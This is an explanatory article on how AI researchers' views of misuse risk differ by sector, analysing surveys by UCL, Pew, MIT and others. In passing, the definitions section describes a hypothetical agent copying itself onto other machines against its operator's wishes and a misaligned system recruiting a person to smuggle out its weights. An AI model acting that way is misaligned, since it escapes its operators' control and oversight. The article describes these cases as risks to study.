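# How AI researchers' views on misuse risk differ by employer and sector

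## What misuse means and where AI researchers work

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means using an AI system in a way that causes harm, whether or not its makers foresaw it. It includes fraud with cloned voices, cyberattacks, help with weapons, and careless uses that hurt someone. AI researchers differ in how much they worry about misuse. They work for universities, companies, governments and non-profit organisations, and some of their views are known from surveys, interviews, staff letters and resignations. Scientists have had similar disagreements about nuclear weapons, missile defence and research on dangerous microbes. Those disputes raised the question, which also applies to AI, of whether employers shape researchers' views or researchers choose employers that fit the views they already hold.

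Nobody can answer that without first settling what people mean by misuse, because a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from the word itself.

### Misuse and its neighbours

Malicious use is misuse in which the user intends the harm. A fraudster who clones a voice to empty a bank account is a malicious user. A landlord who lets a chatbot screen tenants, ignores the vendor's warnings and turns families away because of its errors misuses the system without malice. A result or tool is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, as most general AI models do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of systems that can write working code, which also help people make malware.

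Misuse is distinct from several related harms. In an accident, the system fails while someone is using it properly, for example by getting a drug dose wrong. In misalignment, the system pursues a goal that neither its makers nor its user intended. Harm can also come from ordinary, lawful use on a large scale, as when an illustrator loses her livelihood because clients now generate their own pictures.

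Writers on AI risk categorise it differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses three categories: malicious use, malfunctions (unreliable output and loss of control over a system) and systemic risks such as lost jobs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), uses four: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks, which arise among many people and organisations with no single one at fault. It counts harm as misuse only if the user intends it and it goes against the developer's intent.

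Malware, software meant to damage computers or break into them, shows how the categories overlap. If an extortionist asks a model for a program that locks a hospital's files, and gets it, that is malicious use under every definition. But a security tester hired by the hospital to probe its defences might ask for the same program, and that use is lawful. If the tester then leaves the program on an open server and a thief runs it, both carelessness and malice are involved.

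A hospital clerk might ask a model for a booking form and get code with a security flaw, which an attacker then uses to break in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies flawed code as a malfunction, though the hospital has still suffered a break-in. A model might also run as an agent, acting on its own over many steps, with the task of keeping a server online. If it copied itself onto other machines against the operator's wishes, the result would be malware, even though no human involved was malicious.

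Shah and colleagues expect their four areas to overlap. In one of their examples, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the trained numbers that make up a model.

Work that reduces one danger can increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a future general AI aligned with human goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, though they think methods without this side effect are possible in principle. In the malware case, a model that reliably does what its user wants will do so for the extortionist too. For now, two researchers can disagree about whether the same improvement in obedience made the world safer because one has runaway systems in mind and the other has criminals.

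### Who the misuser is

People who say "misuse" may also have different culprits in mind, such as a criminal, an army, a government or a careless customer, and they often do not specify which. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a University College London (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. They coded "misuse", meaning incorrect or inappropriate use, separately from "malicious use". Their description of malicious use mentions members of the public and criminals, but the respondent they quote as an example complains of "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations". Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents who worried about misuse described a specific use, so the actor and the intention remained unclear.

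This vagueness alone can produce a gap between two groups. Suppose a university department and a company's security team both answer the question "How worried are you about misuse?" If the department is thinking of armies and secret police, and the security team of the phishing gangs it blocks every week, their answers measure worry about different things.

Whether a harm counts as misuse can also depend on what the employer intended. If a company sells its model to an army, and the army uses it to choose targets as the contract allows, the harm does not go against the developer's intent, so it is not misuse under Shah and colleagues' definition. They defined misuse this way because they grouped risks by the safeguards that would work against them, and a developer's access controls do little about a use the developer has approved. But an academic who fears military AI most would find that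 concern missing from their list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts state-associated attackers among malicious users, so a government can commit misuse under its definition, at least when it is hacking.

### Where AI researchers work

"Sector" means the kind of employer, and the usual labels cover very different workplaces. Universities train researchers and publish most of the papers. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many more researchers work at other companies, from chip makers to banks, where they adapt models or build narrow tools and may never have to consider bioweapons in their work. Government laboratories include the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, and newer bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities.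 Defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir are private firms that do much of their business with the state. A survey with a single "industry" category groups their engineers with people who work on film recommendations. Among non-profits, the Allen Institute for AI trains its own models, while others, such as METR, evaluate companies' models.

Companies build nearly all the leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Companies made 87 of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies and universities jointly made five, and academia alone made one. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

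AI papers, by contrast, come mostly from academia. Of the 2024 AI publications whose affiliations Stanford HAI could establish, academia accounted for 68.1%, government institutions for 12.4%, industry for 11.5% and non-profits for 4.6%. Industry's share was about a quarter in the United States, while government institutions had a quarter in China. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and six of the top 100 of 2024, although they made most of the notable models in both years.

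The obvious way to find AI researchers for a survey is to collect names from papers, but most papers come from universities. O'Donovan and colleagues recruited this way. They chose a preprint server partly because people in firms use it, but 77% of their respondents still worked in universities or research organisations.

In 2010, new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada split about evenly between industry and academia, with between 70 and 80 going to each, according to the education chapter of the Stanford HAI report. By 2022, industry took 77% of those who entered academia, industry or government. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) put the private sector's share of American "AI-relevant" PhDs at 70% for 2023, far above its level two decades earlier. Both money and equipment attracted PhDs to industry. Generative AI began in universities, as *Research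 Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts, but commercial firms now have proprietary data and more computing power than even the top research universities.

The movement into industry has slowed recently. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of new AI PhDs entering industry rose only from 280 to 288, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. Industry's share of those entering industry, academia or government fell to 65%. Among all new AI PhDs in 2024, including the self-employed and the unemployed, about 63% went into industry, 32% into academia and 2% into government. Stanford HAI interprets this as evidence against a brain drain from universities.

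The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of a yearly survey of North American departments, covers all computing doctorates, not only those in AI. In a fixed group of departments, industry's share of US-awarded PhDs with known outcomes fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Departments did not know what kind of job more than a quarter of the 2025 US graduates had taken. The figures also cover only first jobs, so they leave out professors who later move to frontier labs.

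Because few new AI PhDs go into government, a random sample of 500 from 2024 would contain only about ten people in government jobs, too few to say much about what government researchers believe. Citizenship also partly affects who can take these jobs, whatever their opinions. US security clearances generally require it, and according to Stanford HAI, 55% of new American PhDs in AI software fields in 2024 were nonresidents.

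The categories also overlap. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google for years, and Yann LeCun ran Facebook's AI laboratory while he held a chair at New York University. A survey that allows only one answer would have counted each of them as either an academic or a company employee. Companies also fund doctoral fellowships and lend computing time to university groups, and military agencies fund university research. A doctoral student who has a company fellowship, uses the company's machines and hopes for a job there would still be counted as an academic, though her incentives may be more like those of the company's staff.

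### Six things a "view on misuse" can be

Even with the misuser named and the employer pinned down, "more worried" can mean several things.

| Kind of view | A question that would bring it out |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | How probable is a mass-casualty attack with AI's help by 2030? |
| Severity | If it happened, how much harm would it do? |
| Rank | Which of your worries about AI is the greatest? |
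| Trust | Whom would you rely on to prevent it? |
| Policy | Should developers publish the weights of their strongest models? |
| Refusal | Which projects would you turn down, or resign over? |

Some studies separate several of these. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts estimated the chances of each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for a set of risks that lists misuse and overreliance separately. They also judged who was responsible for dealing with each risk, meaning who ought to act, who had the skill to act, and whose conduct contributed to the harm. Responsibility in this sense differs from trust, since someone can hold developers most responsible for preventing misuse and still trust them least to do it.

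Likelihood and severity are the easiest to tell apart. An engineer who fights online fraud knows that it will happen tomorrow and that each case will usually do limited harm. A biologist may think an AI-assisted epidemic is very unlikely and still worry about it a great deal. Rank can mislead because it is relative. Someone with ten grave worries about AI may rank misuse fourth and still fear it more than a colleague who ranks it first and has no other worries. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which can only measure rank.

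Worrying about misuse does not commit a researcher to a particular policy either. In the same survey, malicious use was the most common single worry, named in about one in ten answers, yet most respondents wanted advanced models to be open source. In practice, the closest thing to an open-source model is usually an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The two survey results may come from different people, but one person could consistently hold both views if she fears a few companies having sole control of the technology more than she fears criminals having a copy. A frontier-lab employee who rates the danger from criminals the same but trusts his employer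 more would keep the weights private.

Refusal is the hardest of the six to interpret as a measure of worry. A researcher may decline to work on weapons because she thinks it wrong to take part, whatever the odds of disaster. Another may take a job at a frontier lab to work on safeguards because she thinks disaster is quite likely.

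## Surveys of how much researchers worry about misuse

Surveys of AI researchers usually measure only one or two of these six kinds of view. The largest asked respondents to name their greatest worry. An American survey asked how much they trusted companies, and an international panel estimated the chances of disaster. Some surveys compare respondents by employer, but mostly on subjects such as hype, jobs or trust, with little on misuse.

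### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues found AI researchers through arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before, or instead of, publishing them in journals. They collected 43,325 papers posted there between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team invited a random 99,516 of them to take part without pay and sent each two reminders. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

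The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, but only 5,318 finished it. The analysis covers the 4,260 who finished and ticked the consent form, or 4.3% of those invited. Low rates are common in such surveys. Bao and colleagues had a rate of 8% when they surveyed 2,352 AI scientists in a similar way.

Three-quarters of the UCL respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI, and 81% were men. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China, and the survey was available only in English. The only respondents from industry or government were among the 23% who worked outside universities and research organisations. Engineers whose companies keep their research private could not have been invited.

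Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer when asked about their greatest worry. The team gave each answer up to three codes from a list of 51. The two most common worries were malicious use, at 10.6% of answers, and misuse, at 9.9%, ahead of misinformation at 8.8% and lost jobs at 7.1%. The team coded 3.4% of answers as existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.

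The two leading codes are hard to tell apart. The team's sample answer for misuse mentions a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which suggests someone with bad intentions. Combining the two codes avoids this problem and gives a share of 20.5%, or somewhat less if some answers carried both. This total leaves out fraud (0.9%) and manipulation (1.9%), which had their own codes although most people would call them misuse.

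The same respondents looked far more worried about crime when they chose from a list. In a separate question about AI's possible negative effects, 59% ticked an increase in cybercrime, according to Tech Brew (2025). 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent. A person can tick cybercrime because it is clearly going to happen and still write about lost jobs when asked for one worry. The two questions could therefore produce different comparisons between employers, even if the same people answer both.

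### What the UCL team found about employers

O'Donovan and colleagues expected researchers' views to differ by employer, because universities, firms and public bodies give their staff different incentives. In their published comparisons, the comparison group consists mainly or wholly of university researchers.

| Subject | Companies | Comparison group | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype is the greatest worry | 7% | 4% | Significant (p = .00002) |
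| Jobs are the greatest worry | 9% | 7% | No p-value given |
| Environmental harm is the greatest worry | 0% | 2% | Significant (p = .00002) |
| AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 43% | 47% | No significant difference |
| The public worries too much about AI's risks | More agree | Fewer agree | No p-value given |
| Most people do not understand AI's potential risks | Similar | Similar | No significant difference |
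| Computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks | Similar | Similar | No significant difference |
| AI's effects on different groups in society matter | Similar | Similar | No significant difference |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance if the two groups held the same views. The results for hype and the environment are hard to attribute to chance. The result for jobs is weaker, since a two-point gap in groups of this size has a p-value of about 5%, the usual threshold. A team that compared sectors on all 51 codes would expect two or three to cross that threshold by chance alone.

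The finding that company researchers more often think the public worries too much comes closest to showing a general difference in concern, but it doesn't establish how worried they are about misuse. Someone who builds fraud filters at a bank might think the public worries too much about robot uprisings and far too little about cloned voices.

Respondents differed more along some other lines than they did by employer. Among those who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or outdo people at most tasks, was inevitable, 2% named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 10% of those who did not. Bias was the greatest worry for 8% of women and 4% of men.

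O'Donovan and colleagues report no comparison between sectors for malicious use or misuse, the two most common worries in their data. They ran their tests selectively, so they may have found no significant gap or may not have tested for one. The 13 findings in the summary of the team's earlier, longer account, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), compare researchers with the public and optimists with pessimists, but none compares employers. That release contains one PDF and no data file, so outsiders cannot use it to run the test themselves.

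### How large a gap the survey could detect

Even with a test, the survey could only have picked up a fairly large difference. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, and a worry that a share p of them name, the smallest real gap that a study will usually detect is roughly

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The square root is the standard error, which is the typical gap that chance alone would produce between two groups with identical views. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

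Suppose that the people who wrote an answer were spread across sectors in the same way as the whole sample. About 2,860 of them then worked in universities or research organisations, and about 855 in industry or government. With p at 10.6%, the standard error is

√[0.106 × 0.894 × (1/2,860 + 1/855)] = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 2.8 gives a detectable gap of about 3.4 points. For example, the survey would probably have found a difference if 9.8% of university researchers and 13.2% of everyone else had malicious use as their greatest worry. In relative terms that is a big difference, with the second group a third more likely than the first to name it.

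A real gap of two points would have reached significance only about 38% of the time. If the team did run the test and found no significant difference, a large gap would be unlikely but a moderate one would still be quite possible. Combining malicious use with misuse would help a little, because the base rate would rise to about 20% and the detectable gap to 4.4 points, which is about a fifth of the base rate instead of a third.

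The 855 include government staff, so the number of company researchers is smaller. The gap between company and university researchers would therefore have to be even larger than these figures suggest for the survey to detect it.

### Trust in companies

The clearest published difference between employers concerns trust in companies. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey, reports that 60% of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies.

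The Pew team surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States between August and October 2024. It drew them from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research. Too few people from government and non-profits responded for the team to report their answers separately, so the comparison covers only two sectors.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap. Even if only 100 company experts and 500 university experts had answered, two groups with the same views would show a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand surveys. Other differences between the groups could still account for part of it. Among all the experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of women. If the university group had a larger share of women, or of speakers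 from ethics conferences, some of the apparent effect of employer would be due to those differences. The headline figures are not adjusted for them.

Company experts were also judging their own industry when they answered this question. Some may know of safeguards that professors never see, and some may be reluctant to think badly of their colleagues. Still, nearly four in ten company experts had little or no confidence in companies like their employers.

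Distrust of companies overlaps only partly with worry about misuse. A professor might distrust companies because she thinks they will sell surveillance tools to anyone who pays, which is a worry about misuse with a company's help, or because she thinks they will release unreliable medical software, which is a worry about malfunctions. She would count towards the 60% either way. A company researcher could trust his employer completely and still expect criminals to get round its safeguards.

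McClain and colleagues also asked about worries closer to misuse. They found that impersonation and the misuse of personal data were common concerns among both experts and the public, and that 70% of experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. In their key findings, they report these results for experts as a whole and highlight a difference between sectors only on corporate responsibility.

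### Role and specialism

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) directly compared the views of academics, industry staff and AI safety researchers, but on catastrophic risk in general rather than misuse specifically. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

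Participants rated statements from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. These are the average ratings for three of the nine:

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

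Industry staff were slightly more inclined than academics to think the risks are overstated, and slightly less inclined to think safety work is a waste of time. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Safety researchers differed widely from both groups on whether the risks are overstated, by at least 1.7 points on a scale spanning only four.

The groups are very small. Field lists 73 academics, 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers. But every industry average in his results is a whole number divided by 14, and every safety average is a whole number divided by seven, which suggests that only 14 people from industry and seven safety researchers rated the statements. If one of those seven changed an answer by one point, the safety researchers' average would move by 0.14.

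His categories also mix employers with specialisms. He asked people what best described their current work, with academic research, industry and AI safety as separate options. A safety researcher at a frontier lab fitted both industry and AI safety but had to choose one. If she chose AI safety, the industry group lost one of its more worried members. The large gap between safety researchers and everyone else may therefore hide some of the variation within companies.

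The study hardly covered malicious use. It came up mainly in the neutral baseline text, a WIRED article about a way to block malicious use of AI, which Field chose because it left out AGI and human extinction. A few participants brought up misuse themselves. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one replied that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". This person could easily agree in the ratings that catastrophic risks are overstated, and would then look unconcerned.

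### The panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about malicious uses more directly in the MIT study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees its members' anonymous answers between rounds. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025.

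For each of 24 risks, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. One risk covered cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. On average, they estimated a 21% chance (95% confidence interval 15% to 27.5%) of catastrophic harm from this risk by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate fell to 12%.

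"Catastrophic" covered a wide range of outcomes, since either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would qualify. One panellist might have pictured an engineered epidemic, and another a series of expensive bank break-ins. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the risk was also broad, as it included both state programmes for autonomous weapons and lone individuals misusing ordinary AI tools.

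Only panellists who claimed expertise in a risk estimated its severity, and 84 did so for weapons and cyberattacks. These specialists may know the risk best, but they may also have chosen to study it because it alarmed them. In a second question, the whole panel was asked to name the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, ahead of the concentration of power with 23.5%.

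The panellists were a different population from the one UCL surveyed. They needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and many were specialists in policy or ethics. Their answers do not show what ordinary machine-learning researchers in any sector think.

Saeri and colleagues recorded what kind of organisation panellists worked for but reported ratings only for the panel as a whole. Of the 227 who gave an organisation type, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 30 at companies other than frontier labs, 20 at other organisations, 12 in government and nine at frontier labs. If each group had claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks at the same rate as the full panel, the estimates for that risk would include those of about 31 university staff, four government staff and three frontier lab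 staff, and three people are too few to show much about what frontier lab staff in general think.

The written comments are not labelled by employer either. On discrimination by AI, one panellist argued that users should bear more responsibility than the makers of general-purpose systems, because a knife maker blamed for stabbings would end up selling blunt knives. Others put the main responsibility on developers, who decide how a model works. The knife argument could have come from a professor as easily as from someone at a company.

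The method could also shrink a difference between employers. After the first round, panellists saw charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons for them, and could revise their own. Suppose university staff began with an average estimate of 25% and company staff with 15%. If everyone moved a third of the way towards the panel's overall average, the gap would fall from 10 points to 6.7, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

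Some of those changes would be improvements, since people who had misread a definition could correct themselves. The survey also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. The first-round ratings would be best for comparing employers, because panellists had not yet seen what the others thought.

### Surveys about extinction and slowing down

The best-known earlier survey came from AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk. In autumn 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half of them saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

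Such an answer reveals little about misuse because the question covers only the outcome, not its cause. A researcher might reach 5% by imagining a system that escapes human control or a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus. The question also leaves out nearly all the misuse that happens now, since fraud and computer break-ins do not threaten the survival of humanity.

In a more recent survey, reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Their answers may not show how much they worry about misuse. A researcher who fears cyberattacks might want a pause so that defenders can catch up, or oppose one because she expects less careful developers to carry on.

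Field's small survey offers weak evidence of how such preferences might vary by employer. He asked when people should build AGI, defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. About 64% of industry participants answered "soon" or as fast as possible, compared with 51% of academics. But the industry percentages are consistent with a group of 14, in which 64% would be nine people. If two of those nine had answered differently, the industry and academic shares would have been about the same.

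### Who does not answer

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023. Scientific American reported that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed the outlook of people who expect AI to end in disaster. Around six in seven invitees did not take part. Most were probably just busy, but any who declined for his reason would have left the sample more worried than the profession as a whole.

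Self-selection can also make researchers seem more worried than they are. Field notes that people already interested in AI safety may have been keener than sceptics to answer his survey. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about experts who volunteered for a panel on risk. The UCL team also assumes some self-selection among its respondents, though its broader questions gave people with no interest in catastrophe more reason to reply.

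Nonresponse bias distorts a comparison of employers most when it differs between sectors. Suppose malicious use is the greatest worry of 10% of researchers in both universities and companies. In universities, 5% of researchers answer the survey, whatever their views. In companies, only 3% of those who worry most about malicious use answer, perhaps because they fear their employer would object, compared with 5% of the rest. The survey would then show malicious use as the greatest worry of about 10% of university researchers but only about 6% of company researchers.

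Out of 10,000 company researchers, 450 who are not worried about malicious use and 30 who are would then answer the survey. The worried would make up 6.25% of the company answers, against 10% in universities. This would create a false gap of nearly four points, which is more than the 3.4 points that the UCL survey could usually detect. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the false gap more precise.

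Nobody knows whether worried company staff are less likely to reply to surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers' voices to become harder to hear as companies, whose interests tend to encourage secrecy, take over more of the field. But a worried employee might equally welcome an anonymous survey because she cannot speak publicly. Pollsters can often reduce errors from uneven response rates by weighting answers to match known facts about the whole group. The Pew team could not do this for its experts because there is no definitive count of American AI experts.

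### Frontier labs among other companies

A survey that put all companies in one category would miss an important difference between frontier labs and other companies, even if everyone answered it. Suppose 600 company researchers reply, 60 of them from frontier labs, and that malicious use is the greatest worry for 25% of the frontier-lab staff, who see what the strongest models can do, and for 10% of the others. The survey would show only the combined figure of 11.5%, which is 15 people from frontier labs and 54 from other companies.

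In this example, frontier-lab staff are two and a half times as likely as anyone else to name malicious use. But if the university figure is 10%, a reader sees a gap of only 1.5 points and concludes that employers hardly matter. The category could also hide opposite differences, if lab staff worried more than professors while engineers at retailers and film services worried less.

It is easy to ask respondents whether they work at a frontier lab, as Saeri and colleagues did, but harder to find enough who do. By the same formula as before, detecting a five-point gap between frontier-lab staff and the 2,860 university researchers would require answers from about 330 lab staff. The UCL team received 3.7 written answers per hundred invitations, so at that rate it would have had to email nearly 9,000 frontier-lab researchers.

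## Surveys on military work and the views of government staff

A researcher's employer could matter most for views on military AI, because it may influence what she counts as misuse. Almost everyone regards cloning a pensioner's voice to rob him as misuse, so a professor and a bank's engineer can disagree only about how common it is and how to prevent it. But people may not even agree on whether a drone that selects its own targets does harm that should be prevented. A professor may consider it the worst misuse of AI, while an engineer at the defence contractor that built it may think it is working as intended. The official who bought it may believe that it keeps soldiers alive, but be very worried about an enemy having one.

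In early 2026, contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance, as Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues recount in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). People on both sides could still have given a pollster the same answer, that they were very worried about misuse.

The word "safety" is disputed in the same way. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI companies and some AI safety organisations of replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones that speed up military adoption and lower the standards for it. An engineer who uses the newer methods might sincerely describe her job as preventing harm.

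Pollsters can avoid much of this by asking whether people would accept or help with a particular use. Two teams did so in 2019 and another in 2021. Their findings mostly concern refusal and trust, and show little about how likely respondents thought misuse was. The surveys also predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they only cover researchers' views from before armies could buy general-purpose chatbots.

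### Machine learning researchers in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw two of three kinds of military work, picked at random, and rated how strongly they supported or opposed researchers in their country doing each one. The team defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them.

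The averages below are on a scale from −2 (strong opposition) to 2 (strong support). Each row leaves out people who did not know or gave no answer.

| Work for the respondent's own country | Oppose | Neither | Support | University average | Company average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 74% | 14% | 7% | −1.31 | −1.29 |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 41% | 26% | 28% | −0.19 | −0.54 |
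| Military logistics | 14% | 36% | 44% | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Opposition depended heavily on the task. Most respondents (58%) strongly opposed work on the weapons, but few objected to logistics, even though they were told this could include transporting weapons as well as food.

Zhang and colleagues also asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation took up the work. For autonomous weapons, 42% of opponents said they would resign or threaten to resign, which is 31% of everyone shown the question about those weapons. For surveillance, the equivalent share of everyone was 11%. These answers are weak evidence of what people would do, since ticking a box commits them to nothing and a threat to resign can be just a remark to a manager. Still, 59% supported Google's decision to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing images, and only 9% opposed it.

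Researchers' reluctance to do military work may come partly from distrust of the military. Respondents rated how much they trusted various bodies to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations averaged 2.12 and the European Union 1.98. The 56 researchers working in the United States who rated the US military gave it an average of 0.73, while the American public, in a separate survey, gave it 1.56. A researcher and a member of the public could therefore fear a weapon equally but disagree about building it, because the member of the public trusts the people who would control it more than the researcher does.

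### University and company researchers compared

University and company researchers' average answers on autonomous weapons differed by only 0.02 points. The margin of error is about a quarter of a point, so a large difference between the two groups is very unlikely.

Company researchers were more opposed than university researchers to building surveillance tools, with a gap of 0.35 between the groups. If the groups held the same views, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With three kinds of work to compare, the chance of at least one such gap is about 9%. The result is therefore weak evidence of a difference, and it counts against the idea that working for a company makes researchers less concerned about misuse.

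Respondents' views differed more by where they had taken their first degree than by where they worked. Those who had studied in China slightly supported work on surveillance tools, with an average of 0.21, while those who had studied in Europe opposed it, with an average of −0.52. Both groups opposed work on autonomous weapons, with averages of −0.89 for those who had studied in China and −1.46 for those who had studied in Europe. A company with many staff who studied in China could therefore appear more comfortable with surveillance work than a European university, even if working there had not changed anyone's views.

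In another part of the survey, Zhang and colleagues compared the two groups on misuse more directly than the UCL or Pew surveys did. Respondents rated how important it was, over the next ten years, for companies and governments to manage particular problems carefully. The scale ran from 0 for not at all important to 3 for very important. Four of the 13 problems were forms of misuse:

| Problem | University | Company |
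|---|---|---|
| AI cyberattacks | 2.32 | 2.50 |
| AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties | 2.47 | 2.67 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 2.45 | 2.48 |
| Misuse of lethal autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.49 |

Company researchers rated all four slightly higher, but only the gap on surveillance reaches the usual 5% threshold, and only barely. This gap fits their stronger opposition to building surveillance tools. However, both results come from the same small group (52 company researchers rated surveillance as a problem, and 77 rated the tools), so the opposition to the tools adds little independent support.

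The team also ran a regression across all 13 problems to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Neither a university job nor a company job had a significant effect on how important people thought the problems were. Men rated them 0.28 points lower than women and other respondents did.

The word "misuse" is ambiguous in the item on weapons, which was about treaties "to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons". The phrase implies that such weapons also have a proper use, but someone who wants them banned outright and someone who wants them kept from terrorists could both have answered "very important".

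In Zhang's survey, trust averaged over the seven Western companies on the list was 1.20 among university researchers and 1.09 among company researchers. Five years later, Pew found that company experts were clearly more trusting of companies than university experts were. Some of the change may come from the questions, since Pew asked about US companies as a whole, whereas a Google researcher answering Zhang's questions could rate Google highly and Facebook close to zero. Pew also drew on business and policy conferences, whose company speakers may be more enthusiastic about their industry than people who write technical papers.

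Zhang and colleagues warn that researchers who mainly develop products may rarely publish at these conferences, so their views could be missing. They used public information to find where people worked and counted those with both university and company jobs in both groups. This is more accurate than assigning each person to one group, but the overlap pulls the two averages closer together. University researchers were overrepresented, making up 80% of respondents and 68% of a sample of non-respondents. The share with company jobs was almost the same, at 35% and 36% respectively, so company researchers as a whole do not seem to have avoided the survey, but we cannot tell from these figures whether the worried ones did.

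### Checking research for harm before publication

Researchers can prevent misuse by refusing military contracts or by withholding dangerous results. Zhang and colleagues described a "pre-publication review" for work with some chance of doing harm. The review would be a discussion of at least an hour that included the senior authors and could lead to a decision not to publish something. About 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions, including firms, governments and universities, should hold such reviews, while a third disagreed.

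Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety research. That may be because learning about the risks persuades people that reviews are worthwhile, or because people who already worry about harm are drawn to the subject.

Most respondents (84%) thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. University and company researchers did not differ significantly on how much to share. The largest difference was over trained models, which university researchers rated 3.54 on a scale of openness from 0 to 5 and company researchers rated 3.05. A preference for keeping models private could reflect worry about misuse, but companies also have a commercial reason to keep models from competitors.

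### Engineers and Pentagon projects

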